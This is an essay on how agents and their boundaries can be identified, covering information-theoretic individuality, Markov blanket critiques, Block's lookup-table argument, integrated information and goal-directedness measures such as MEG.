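The first measure is how well the system's present predicts its future. The second is how much the system's present adds to that prediction for someone who already knows the environment, and the third is how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the system. Four systems, each with a single on-off state that starts at random, show how these measures can differ.

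| How the system gets its next state | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its present state | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It copies an environment that changes at random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It has copied, and goes on copying, an environment that never changes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It turns on if either it or a random environment was on, but not both | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The third system scores like a well-adapted organism, which already contains the relevant information about its surroundings. In the fourth, the system and the environment are predictive only when taken together. Krakauer and colleagues associate this pattern with microbes that depend on continuing exchange with their surroundings.

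The first system could be a coin that someone tossed once and left on a table. It has the highest possible score for both kinds of individuality, but it is no more an agent than Dennett's lectern. Krakauer and colleagues can exclude it because they also require the system to have some way of correcting errors, like the mechanisms that hold a body's temperature steady, but that requirement isn't part of the three formulas.

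The formulas don't settle the boundary either. Two tossed coins on opposite sides of the world have an A* of 2 bits, so the pair scores higher than either coin alone. Krakauer and colleagues prove that neither measure of individuality can fall as the system takes in more of its environment, and they conclude that a precise boundary requires a penalty for size. Without a penalty, no part can score higher than the whole. There are also many possible boundaries to compare. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is more than a million for twenty variables.

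In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) corrected for group size by dividing each group's score by its number of members, so that two unconnected coins score no higher than one. They applied this to a model of evolution in which each species' success depends on the others around it, running 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations for each mutation rate. Up to a mutation rate of 0.03, groups of five or six species predicted their own futures best. At 0.04 the best size was three, and at 0.042 it was a single species. Above about 0.05, no stable populations formed, and there were no individuals of any size.

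So the natural unit in this model depends on how fast its species mutate, even when the other rules stay the same. It also depends to some extent on dividing by size, since a gentler penalty could favour larger groups and a harsher one smaller groups.

### Searching for agents in unlabelled data

Unsupervised Agent Discovery is a procedure for finding agents in recordings of, say, hundreds of variables from a simulated world, without knowing in advance which variables belong together. It first discards variables that hardly change. It then sorts the rest into a chosen number of clusters, putting variables that share a lot of mutual information in the same cluster.

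Next the procedure tests whether each cluster has a blanket. A cluster passes if its next internal state and the next state of the outside world are independent, within a tolerance, given the cluster's present internal, sensory and active variables. If clusters fail, the procedure tries again with fewer of them. Once they pass, it labels each cluster's variables as sensory, active or internal, and treats everything else as external to that cluster.

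Its developer tried it on simulated worlds containing a few simple controllers whose true boundaries were known. The procedure quickly merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted. This happens because two interacting controllers leak information to each other, so they fail the test as separate clusters and pass once the number of clusters falls and they are grouped together. A looser tolerance would keep more of them separate, but would also accept clusters with wrong boundaries.

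Variables that rarely changed often ended up in the wrong group. The mutual information between two variables can't exceed the entropy of either, and an alarm that is on one step in a thousand has an entropy of only about 0.011 bits. Its mutual information even with the machine it belongs to is therefore almost impossible to measure unless the recording is very long. The developer made the simulated controllers change state more often, which made the test work but avoided the problem. Real agents have many parts, such as an emergency brake, that matter because of what they do on rare occasions.

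The procedure counted several solar panels in different places as one agent because they responded to sunlight in exactly the same way. The group passed the blanket test, but each panel would also pass alone if its state depends only on the light at its own sensor, because nothing outside could then reduce uncertainty about the panel once the sensor's reading is known. The grouping therefore came from the clustering step, which put the panels together because identical panels share as much information as any two things can.

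More recording would not fix this as long as the panels stay identical, but shading one with a piece of cardboard would, because it changes that panel and leaves the others as they were. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) bases a general theory on this point. Two exact copies have the same contents, so only their responses to disturbance can show that they are two. The same point will matter for identical copies of an AI model.

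Even if the boundary is correct, the thing inside it may not have goals. The procedure's developer proposes to infer goals from each cluster's inputs and outputs, but the program doesn't yet do this.

### Everything has a blanket

In a network of causes, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Every variable therefore has one. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues conclude that we can't use a blanket to determine what is inside and what is outside, because we have to decide what is inside before we can find the blanket.

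Bruineberg and colleagues make the point with a simulation that Friston published in 2013, in which particles drift through a "primordial soup" and clump together. The result looks like a cell, with a layer of blanket particles around an interior. Friston defined the eight most densely connected particles as internal, and that choice determined which particles formed the blanket. The blanket surrounded the internal particles, as one would expect when forces act only over short distances. He also counted only the electrochemical influences between particles and left out the mechanical ones, which Bruineberg and colleagues say he did not explain.

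Their other example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer can make neurons in the spine fire and the leg kick, and so can a command from the patient's own brain. If the brain's command is the internal variable, its blanket has to include the hammer, which makes the hammer part of the patient's boundary. The blanket has to include it because someone who knows that the neurons fired and then learns that the hammer struck will think a deliberate command less likely.

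The hammer acts on the neurons only through a tendon. Adding the tendon to the diagram would make it less crude, but would also make the blanket harder to regard as a physical wall. The tendon would replace the hammer in the blanket, even though nothing about the leg or the hammer had changed.

Bruineberg and colleagues therefore distinguish two ideas that share a name. A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a model that helps a statistician decide which variables to ignore. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and the world. They accept the first and don't claim that the second is impossible, but they argue that it needs assumptions of its own because the mathematics alone doesn't justify it. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies blankets to product design, similarly distinguishes the formal property of a graph, which has no physical meaning by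 itself, from its interpretation as a surface.

Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, challenge the critique's account of what blankets are, whereas *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that the critique does not go far enough, because Friston blankets would not serve their supporters' purposes even if we accepted them.

The distinction seems right because the cracked thermostat gains or loses a statistical boundary when the tolerance changes, but its physical casing stays the same.

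### Boundaries that leak and move

In a commentary on the same debate, Buckley argues that blankets should be very rare in living things, which is a problem even for those who accept them as real boundaries. The idea of a blanket comes from networks without loops, but an organism and its surroundings act on each other continually. These loops create dependencies between inside and outside that the blanket doesn't remove. The obvious remedy is to tolerate some remaining dependence. That makes being a blanket a matter of degree, which is probably more realistic, but someone then has to decide how much dependence is too much.

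Agents also move and replace their material. If the variables are temperatures at fixed points in a room, no fixed set of them can be the boundary of a person who walks across it. One can instead use variables that travel with the person, such as skin temperature, but measuring them requires a way to find the skin. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) describes algorithms that search data for boundaries that can change over time, so the investigator doesn't have to supply the boundaries.

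A statistical boundary can appear and disappear over time. *Community First Theory* reports measurements on *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism, as a group of related cells grew and divided. Early on, 97 per cent of the cells had futures strongly tied to those of their siblings. In the middle phase, 27 per cent had become informationally closed, meaning that knowing about a cell's siblings added almost nothing to predictions made from its own state. Some of the coupling returned before the next division. The cells had membranes throughout, so the physical and informational boundaries did not coincide.

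Doubrovinski defines a version of the boundary using interventions. A region counts as autonomous over some period if disturbing it fully determines what happens in a later region, while disturbing the ring of cells around it has almost no effect there. This is closer to what people mean by a wall than a correlation in recorded data is, because it depends on what would happen if someone interfered.

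He tests it on a grid where a cell turns on if an odd number of its four neighbours were on. Under this rule, any pattern splits into four copies that travel outwards. For a square of 16 cells, he calculates how much a disturbance in the surrounding ring affects one of the four later regions. The effect is 2 bits after four steps, 12 after five, and zero after eight. It returns on the ninth step and vanishes again on the sixteenth. The numbers are the same for every square of that size, whatever it contains, so no square stands out as an individual. This result is sensible for a world in which everything gets copied. It also shows that the test can find no individuals, unlike a blanket search that starts from a chosen interior, which always returns a blanket.

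### Do the best scale and the boundary coincide?

*Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning*, a working draft from February 2026, tries to join this view to Hoel's. It claims that in systems under selection, the scale with the most effective information is also the scale at which Markov blankets form. If that were true, searching for that scale would also find the agents.

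The draft proposes to calculate effective information for many groupings of a system's states and keep the grouping with the highest value. The next step is to find, at that scale, the simplest network of parts exchanging messages that would produce the observed behaviour. Clusters in the network with many strong internal connections and few external ones count as agents. The scale is chosen first because causal relations are sharpest at the best scale, so the network should be easiest to recover there. This reasoning is plausible, and would make the procedure worth trying even if the larger claim failed.

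The larger claim rests on "causal power", which the draft defines as the fraction of the future that a system A determines:

CP(A) = I(Future; A) / H(Future).

The argument is that selection favours systems that control their futures, and that a system gains control by forming a clean boundary that lets it predict its environment. A coherent inside and a well-separated outside are also supposed to produce high effective information. If so, the same process would produce both the best scale and the blanket.

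However, the formula does not measure control. It would give a barometer that always fell before a storm a great deal of "causal power" over the weather. The draft then treats this quantity as equivalent to having little uncertainty about the environment, which is different from both that quantity and control. For example, a prisoner may know the prison's routine perfectly but have no control over it.

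Effective information also does not depend on where the boundaries are. For example, two lamps might each keep their own state at every step, while two others swap states. Both pairs have four joint states, each with a different successor, so both have the full 2 bits of effective information, and no grouping can do better. The best scale is therefore the same for both pairs, even though each lamp's future depends only on itself in the first pair and only on the other lamp in the second. Any match between scale and boundary would have to come from selection, and the draft mostly asserts that selection produces it.

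There is reason to doubt that selection always produces a clean statistical boundary. A virus can't reproduce without the machinery of the cell it infects, and Krakauer and colleagues describe the active virus as consisting largely of parts its host encodes. Yet it persists and adapts very well without a clean boundary. In the simulations of Rajpal and colleagues, selection operated at every mutation rate that allowed stable populations, but the most self-predictive unit still ranged from one species to six.

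The draft reports no experiment. A fair test would be to evolve simulated organisms with known boundaries, then measure effective information and leakage at every scale, both in these organisms and in similar systems that had not undergone selection. If the two measures peaked together only in the evolved systems, the result would support the claim.

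## The view that internal organisation decides, not behaviour

Some philosophers and scientists think that what goes on inside a system decides whether it has a mind. Finding the system's boundary does not show what goes on inside it. In their view, two systems could respond identically to every possible input even though only one of them thinks.

### A stored reply for every conversation

The best-known argument for this view comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines a machine that must hold an hour-long typed conversation. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers lists all those in which the second speaker's remarks make sense throughout. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the second line. When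 the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and prints the fourth.

The machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed, yet Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The argument also applies to a robot whose senses distinguish only a finite number of signals, since it could have a stored movement for every possible history of what it has seen, heard and felt.

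Block argues against a fairly demanding criterion, which counts a system as intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any series of remarks, including ones that nobody ever makes. Changing the input therefore can't expose the machine, so the machine is a problem for the predictive criterion too. An observer can predict it well by treating it as Aunt Bertha, whereas describing it as a device would mean listing the whole table. The bigger the table, the more strongly this comparison favours attributing a mind to the machine.

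Kenton and colleagues' definition gives a different answer. The machine isn't an agent by itself, because it follows a fixed rule. The machine together with its programmers may be one, because the programmers would have stored different replies if the replies had had different effects. This fits Block's claim that the intelligence on display is the programmers'.

His argument allows for minds that work differently from human ones. He also imagines Martians who behave as people do but turn out to process information quite differently, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that some internal processes, such as looking up stored answers, are too simple to count as thinking, however good the answers are.

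### How big the table would be

Block roughly estimates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013) calculates the size in more detail in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. Even if each remark has at most 85 words, nearly all from a list of 10,000 common ones, the judge can make about 10³⁶⁷ different remarks at every turn. Fifty exchanges then require a table whose number of entries has more than 17,000 digits. The observable universe has a volume of only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and the Planck length is the unit physicists use for the smallest meaningful distances.

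Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a conversation such a machine could sustain. At 200 words a minute and about 5 bits a word, speech carries some 16.7 bits a second, so every extra second multiplies the table by about 100,000. If a machine of radius r can store αr³ bits, where α depends on how densely it packs them, its limit in seconds is

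t = log₂(αr³) / 16.7.

The limit is about 37 seconds if every cubic Planck length of the universe stores one bit, and making the universe's radius ten times larger adds only 0.6 seconds. Allowing for the time signals need to travel to and from the storage lowers the limit to 27 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile and a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre, the limit is less than six seconds.

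Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly, then nothing could have that capacity without being intelligent, even in a universe with different physics. In 1978, responding to an early version of the argument, Dennett suggested a revised definition, under which a system would count as intelligent only if it responded sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block points out that this adds a condition on how the system produces its responses, which is what he was arguing for.

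He is right about the principle. The table would be too large to exist in this universe, so anything here that talks sensibly for an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Behaviour is therefore good evidence of a mind, but because it rules out a particular kind of internal organisation, anyone who relies on the size of the table has already accepted that internal organisation matters.

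### Could the table think?

A bolder reply is that the machine would have a mind after all. McDermott assumes that a program could think like Aunt Bertha. Compilers, the software that prepares programs to run, sometimes speed up a program by "unrolling" a loop, which means replacing a repeated instruction with several written-out copies. Because the conversation ends after an hour, one could in principle keep transforming the program this way until it was only a gigantic list of rules of the form "if the judge has typed this, print that". No step changes the program's behaviour, and McDermott asks at which step the program stops being intelligent.

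A series of small steps can still end somewhere very different, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. Also, before a table can store a reply in place of the steps that lead to it, something has to carry out those steps, and it has to do this for every possible conversation. McDermott refuses to consider tables written by actors, because a judge who used one would in effect be talking to the actors after a delay. The same objection seems to apply to a table filled in by running a thinking program.

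Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, defends the machine more directly. He imagines replacing someone's brain with a computer linked to the body by radio. The computer looks up each pattern of sensory signals in a spreadsheet, which gives the signals to send to the muscles and the number of the sheet to open next. Pelczar holds that this person would have the same beliefs and desires as before. One of his arguments is that evolution selected brains mainly for how they make bodies behave, and also mainly for their cognitive traits. He therefore identifies those traits with the ways a brain's outputs depend on its inputs.

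An opponent can answer that brains guide behaviour by thinking, in which case selecting for the behaviour doesn't make the method irrelevant. Pelczar acknowledges this answer but asks for a good reason to think the method matters. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson offer one. They say the machine is static, because its makers wrote everything down in advance and only its place in the table changes.

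Pelczar replies that the machine's past does affect what it does, by determining which sheet is open. He adds that a person would still think if a demon had written down every possible state of their brain before they were born, and then used these notes to move the brain from each state to the next. This shows that writing the answers down in advance needn't prevent thinking. But the brain still passes through all its usual states between a question and its answer, and the spreadsheets leave those states out.

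### Mechanisms that contribute together

Block admits that he can't say what kind of "richness" his machine lacks. Other researchers have tried to describe the organisation of a cognitive system more exactly, which also gives them a way to say where the system ends.

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins proposed in 1995 that the boundary lies where the density of interaction drops steeply. He used "interaction" to mean the steps that transform information as it passes between people, instruments and other media. He concluded that the crew of a naval vessel and many of its tools sometimes form a single cognitive system.

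Rupert (2019), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, instead identifies the cognitive system with a lasting set of mechanisms that contribute together, in varying combinations, to many kinds of intelligent behaviour. For each kind of task, one works out how likely some mechanisms are to contribute given that certain others do. One then ranks these probabilities, finds a natural gap between the high and low ones, and counts how often each mechanism appears above the gap. The mechanisms with high counts, again separated from the rest by a gap, make up the cognitive system.

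His example is a person avoiding obstacles. One mechanism in her visual system detects edges, one judges distance by comparing the images in her two eyes, and one works out shapes from shading. These three nearly always contribute together. A fourth mechanism, which controls her movements, also contributes when she crosses a familiar room in the dark, so its activity is weaker evidence that the visual mechanisms are contributing. Even with only four mechanisms and one task, there are 50 probabilities to rank.

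A tool with one use scores badly on this measure, because it has high probabilities for only one kind of task. A phone that someone relied on for nearly everything might qualify, and so might Otto's notebook if it helped him with enough different tasks. A crew that interacts densely while it works out the ship's position, but does little else as a unit, could satisfy Hutchins's criterion and fail Rupert's. A mind made of separate modules that hardly affect one another can satisfy Rupert's and fail Hutchins's, because Rupert requires only that mechanisms contribute to the same behaviour, just as two people can reliably give to the same charity without influencing each other.

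At first Rupert calculated the probabilities from a person's history. But as people age, they tend to perform some tasks with areas nearer the front of the brain, and their history may still include mechanisms that no longer work. He now prefers to ask what each mechanism would contribute in realistic circumstances, which brings his criterion closer to one based on interventions.

The boundary still depends partly on judgements made before the calculation. Oxygen contributes to everything a person does, so the ranking would make it part of her mind. Rupert excludes it because it contributes just as much to processes that have nothing to do with intelligence. He excludes light because it isn't a lasting mechanism, and any given bit of it contributes only once. These exclusions are sensible, but the investigator also has to start with a subject whose behaviour needs explaining, and so already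 has a rough idea of where the system is.

The measure also can't distinguish a mind from Block's machine. The machine's stored conversations and search routine contribute together to every reply on every topic, so they are as integrated as two mechanisms can be. Rupert's criterion is therefore more useful for locating the boundary of a cognitive system than for showing that one exists.

### Integrated information

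Tononi, who helped to develop effective information, also developed integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. One can use its central measure, Φ, to draw a boundary without accepting what the theory says about experience. Roughly, Φ measures how much a system's causal influence on itself depends on its parts working together. For each way of dividing the system into two parts, one replaces the signals from one part to the other with random noise and calculates how much influence is lost. The division that loses the least influence determines Φ.

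Φ distinguishes the pairs of lamps that effective information could not. If each lamp keeps its own state, cutting the pair apart loses nothing, so Φ is zero and the lamps are two separate systems. If the lamps swap states, noise in one direction destroys one of the two bits, so the pair scores 1 bit in a simplified version of the calculation. Adding an unconnected third lamp reduces the score to zero, because cutting it off loses nothing. The boundary therefore falls around the swapping pair, without the size penalty that the measures of Krakauer and colleagues needed.

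To choose a scale, one repeats the calculation for coarse-grained descriptions and selects the combination of parts and scale with the highest Φ. In 2020 researchers applied this method to a simulated agent with a small neural network and found that Φ was highest at a macroscale. The same calculation gave both a boundary and a scale, so no separate argument was needed to show that the two coincide. But the calculation requires complete knowledge of how the network behaves, and the number of possible boundaries, cuts and groupings grows so quickly that computing an exact answer for a brain is infeasible.

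The boundary may also fall in an odd place. A thermostat's sensor affects its switch, but the switch does not act directly on the sensor. Cutting influence in that direction loses nothing, so the two together score zero. The switch does affect the sensor indirectly, by running the heater that warms the air, so every cut through this larger loop destroys some influence. By this measure, the thermostat, heater and air have a better claim to be one system than the sensor and switch alone.

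### Three classes of information processing

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* proposes a minimum standard for the inside of an agent. In a Class I system, the output R is the input I multiplied by a factor α that doesn't depend on the input, plus some random error ε:

R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t).

A Class II system can transform its input in more complicated ways and can remember past inputs, but it always follows the same rule T. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes in response to the system's own outputs:

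Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ),

where G determines how the rule changes. The paper argues that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

It illustrates the classes with three simulated devices. The first is a simple thermostatic switch, and the second is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. The third is a memristor with an added mechanism that slowly adjusts its sensitivity and baseline, much as a sensory receptor adapts to a constant stimulus.

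The paper plots each device's output against its input to look for memory, which shows up as a loop. It looks for adaptation by fitting straight lines to four-second stretches of data as the input speeds up from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second, and checking whether the slope changes. It also measures how long the output takes to reverse after the input reverses.

| Device | Class | Output against input | Slope | Delay |
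|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostatic switch | I | Two fixed levels of response | Constant | None |
| Memristor | II | A loop that repeats exactly | Settles to a constant | Small and constant |
| Adaptive memristor | III | A loop that drifts | Rises as the input speeds up | Keeps growing |

The tests separate these devices clearly, but the paper does not try to measure precisely how adaptive each one is. The classes are also harder to apply than the results suggest. The paper lists on/off thermostats as examples of both Class I and Class II. In its simulation, a timer flips the switch regardless of the input, which is not how a thermostat works. A thermostat that switches on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C has to store which of these it reached last, so it should belong in Class II.

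The distinction between Class II and Class III has the same problem as the distinction between a policy and its inputs. The paper says that an ordinary memristor follows a fixed rule, because the equations governing its internal state stay the same even as that state changes. But fixed equations also govern the adaptive memristor's sensitivity and baseline. If these also count as internal states, the adaptive memristor belongs in Class II too.

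Even if we accept the classes, this kind of adaptation is much weaker than the kind Kenton and colleagues require. The adaptive memristor adjusts to its own recent activity, whatever effect that activity has on the world. The paper requires less because it offers only a necessary condition for agency, so passing the test is very little evidence that a system is an agent.

A more basic problem is that all these tests use only inputs and outputs, although the paper argues that behaviour alone is not enough evidence. A lookup table could store the adaptive memristor's output for every possible input history, to any desired precision, and would pass every test without adapting.

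### Which organisation matters?

People who agree that internal organisation matters can still disagree about nearly every case. For example, unrolling a network with loops that runs for a limited time produces a one-way network that behaves identically but has a Φ of zero. McDermott's argument implies that no intelligence has been lost. Block also considers a computer that predicts a person's every response by calculating the paths of all the particles in her body. He suspects that it would not be intelligent, though its processing is far from simple and it doesn't need a table that grows with the conversation. He concludes that mindless machines with intelligent behaviour probably have no interesting kind of processing in common. If so, his example can refute a purely behavioural definition but can't supply a test to replace it.

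Anyone who requires the right organisation must also find out what a system's organisation is. This is often possible without opening the system up, as when psychologists infer how people process information from their mistakes and response times. Someone who takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, for example, is probably working the answers out. Patterns of errors and delays are evidence of internal organisation in any system that could exist in this universe. They would mislead us about McDermott's version of the lookup machine, which stores a time for every character it prints, including the pauses in which Aunt Bertha would be doing the sum, but no such machine could exist.

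## Whether boundaries and scales are discovered or chosen by the observer

Every test described so far requires the investigator to choose something, such as which candidate goals to list, which variables to include in a causal diagram, how often to set each state, or how much leakage to tolerate at a boundary. A different choice can change whether a system counts as an agent, so perhaps the results reflect only the investigator's choices.

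Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of agency holds only relative to a set of prior choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from a 2009 definition by Xabier Barandiaran and others, in which an agent is separate from its surroundings, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its actions to pursue that goal. They try to show that each of these conditions requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

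### Four choices behind a judgement of agency

The most familiar choice is where to draw the system's boundary. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. For some activities it makes sense to count the stick as part of the person who is acting and observing, and for others as a separate object. One could reply that this doesn't make agency relative, because the person is one system, the person with the stick is another, and there may be a fact about whether each is an agent. Abel and colleagues accept that the boundary may be a special case for this reason, but say their argument does not rest on it alone.

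An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings is doing something, but a wall being knocked down by a wrecking ball is not. Making this precise requires a causal diagram, and the result depends on which variables the diagram contains. The thermometer that Kenton and colleagues discuss counts as a decision only if the diagram leaves out its blueprint. The diagram with the blueprint is better because the other one omits a cause.

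Goals are harder because, whatever a system does, some goal fits its behavior. Ruling out trivial goals requires a principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help with prediction, and that principle doesn't come from the system itself.

Calling a system adaptive requires a similar choice. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh pointed out in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so we have to ask what it adapts to. For example, the program that always moves towards visible cheese is adaptive if a change of movement is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change.

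I think some of these choices cast more doubt than others on the idea that agents are discovered. If one person counts a change of movement as adaptation and another counts only a change of rule, they use the word differently and may still agree about the program. The choice of goals matters more, because people who agree about the boundary and the meaning of every word can still get opposite answers if they choose different goals, as happened with the triangle that turned towards a different balloon on the way.

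### Relative like velocity, or arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues describe the choices as arbitrary, but the term "reference frame" suggests a weaker claim. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Her velocity depends on the frame, but it is not a matter of opinion, because it can be measured once the frame is specified. Adding the train's speed converts her speed relative to the train into her speed relative to the ground. This rule also shows which quantities are the same in both frames, such as the speed at which she moves away from her seat.

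As with velocity, the calculations in earlier sections have definite answers once we specify a boundary, a set of variables, a list of goals and a standard for adaptation. But velocity also has a rule for converting results between frames, which agency mostly lacks. For example, nobody has a rule for converting a result for the thermostat alone into one for the thermostat with its designers. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof that agency depends on one, so for now the comparison with physics is only an analogy.

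They do suggest that people could choose between frames by how much each helps them predict or explain. That would make the choice less arbitrary, but it might not identify one best frame, because frames can differ in what they predict. For example, a forecast of the next chess move and a forecast of every cell on the grid answer different questions.

### A measure relative to a stated goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a measure called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Following Dennett, it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour. Much of the frame is explicit, because the investigator names the choices under study and the outcomes that a goal might concern.

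Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is on its left or its right, and goes to the cheese eight times in ten. To find out how well "it wants the cheese" predicts this, one needs a model of a mouse that wants the cheese but sometimes fails to get it. The paper's answer is to take each possible rate of success and find the most random way of behaving that achieves it. The model then assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and its level of skill. For a single choice it has the form

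P(d|s) = e^(βU(d,s)) / Σ e^(βU(d′,s)),

where U(d,s) is the average value of doing d in situation s, and the sum runs over all the available actions d′. The number β stands for skill. At zero the model chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably.

MEG is the predictive accuracy of the best such model, minus the accuracy of blind guessing. With n available actions,

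MEG = max over β of the average of [ln P(d|s) − ln(1/n)].

If the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the best value of β for this mouse is about 0.69, which makes the model choose the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The model's average log probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so MEG, the difference, is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. MEG adds up over several choices, so a longer task can provide more evidence of a goal.

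The comparison with guessing fixes a weakness of the balloon test, which could strongly favour one description even when both did worse than chance. However, β can be negative, so a mouse that avoided the cheese eight times in ten would also score 0.19. The paper accepts this, on the grounds that MEG measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. One could give systems that do worse than chance a negative score.

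MEG also has a few rules for moving between frames, as velocity does. Doubling the value of every outcome doesn't change the score, because halving β gives the same model. An outcome that the system can't influence always gives a score of zero.

A third rule concerns means and ends. Suppose the mouse's moves affect its dinner only through its final position, so that someone who knows the position learns nothing more about the dinner from the moves. Then the mouse must score at least as high for goals about position as for goals about dinner, because any goal about dinner can be replaced with one that values each position by the average dinner value it leads to. The new goal predicts exactly the same behaviour. An investigator who looks only at position will therefore still detect a goal about dinner, although she may mistake it for a goal about position.

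If the goal is unknown, the investigator takes the system's highest score across some class of goals. The class has to exclude goals about the system's own actions. Otherwise any system that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score for "wanting" to do what it does, which is the same problem as in the lectern example.

The experiments used a simulated grid with four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between these corners, and three times in ten the wind carries the agent one square further up than its chosen move would. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for landing on a cliff square, and loses 1 for any other square. The researchers calculated MEG both for this known goal and for the best goal that a small neural network could represent.

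They first made the agent act at random in a growing share of its moves, from a tenth to nine tenths. Both scores fell towards zero, as they should. Then they kept the agent's behaviour optimal but made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three and four. The score for the true goal fell, because more ways of behaving now did well and success was weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best unknown goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal square, and a narrower goal that valued only the nearest squares predicted its path better than its true goal did.

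### Coarser and finer goals

That last result illustrates the main objection to such measures. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) points out that one can nearly always make a goal more or less specific and still fit the behaviour. A tennis player who wins in straight sets may have wanted to win, to win by a wide margin, or to win within an hour. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese right now, or an end to its hunger. If the behaviour satisfies all of a goal's conditions and one more, there is no obvious way to tell whether the extra condition was part of the goal.

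They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

More experiments can answer part of this. Experimenters can offer the mouse a different cheese, feed it first, or let it claim cheese that it can't eat until tomorrow. They can watch whether the tennis player keeps attacking when she is far ahead. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely predict well in the situations observed so far. Each experiment rules out some goals and leaves others, and the process never finishes. But two goals still differ factually if they lead to different predictions about an experiment nobody has done yet. If they lead to the same predictions about every experiment that anyone could do, the predictive criterion doesn't need to distinguish them.

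A relation between two things also need not be subjective. Whether a key fits a lock doesn't depend on anyone's point of view. Rajcic and Søgaard do establish that a score means little on its own. "This mouse has a goal-directedness of 0.19" is incomplete, like "this key fits", because it mentions only one of the two things being related.

In another of their examples, the maze has no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, and the mouse scores zero however hungry it is. It also scores zero in an example where a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. These scores correctly measure the evidence, since behaviour in such a maze reveals nothing about wanting cheese, but they would be badly wrong as measures of how goal-directed the mouse is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* makes the same distinction, and warns that a lack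 of evidence doesn't show a lack of goals. It adds that two almost identical systems can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different parts of the world.

In another example, two mice can each see what the other does. If one walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or just have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which. Each mouse therefore has to model the other, including the other's model of it. Treating the second mouse as part of the environment makes the calculation possible, but that is another choice of frame, and it could easily give the wrong answer.

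Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether a system's goals can be found by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this to show that systems don't encode goals directly, because many different weights can serve the same goal. I find this result less convincing than their argument about specificity. Networks that can do only one task must differ in their weights from networks that can do only the other, so the classifier may simply have failed to find the difference. They acknowledge this possibility.

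### Where the extra fifth of a bit came from

The dispute about scale is similar, but here a theorem settles part of it.

In the four-state system, setting every state equally often gave 0.81 bits. Setting the two groups equally often, with state 4 half the time and each of the three random states a sixth of the time, gave 1 bit. Suppose the experimenter uses those second frequencies but goes on recording all four states. Each state also follows with the same frequency, so the total uncertainty about the next state is

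H(E) = 3 × (1/6) × log₂ 6 + (1/2) × log₂ 2 ≈ 1.79 bits.

Half the time the experimenter has set one of the random states, which leaves log₂ 3 bits of uncertainty, and the other half of the time there is none. The average uncertainty is 0.79 bits. Subtracting that from 1.79 bits leaves exactly 1 bit, the same as for the two groups.

The two descriptions agree at other frequencies too.

| Share of trials that start in state 4 | Bits, four states | Bits, two groups |
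|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Hoel's calculation compares 0.81 from the four-state column with 1 from the two-group column, and those figures come from different experiments.

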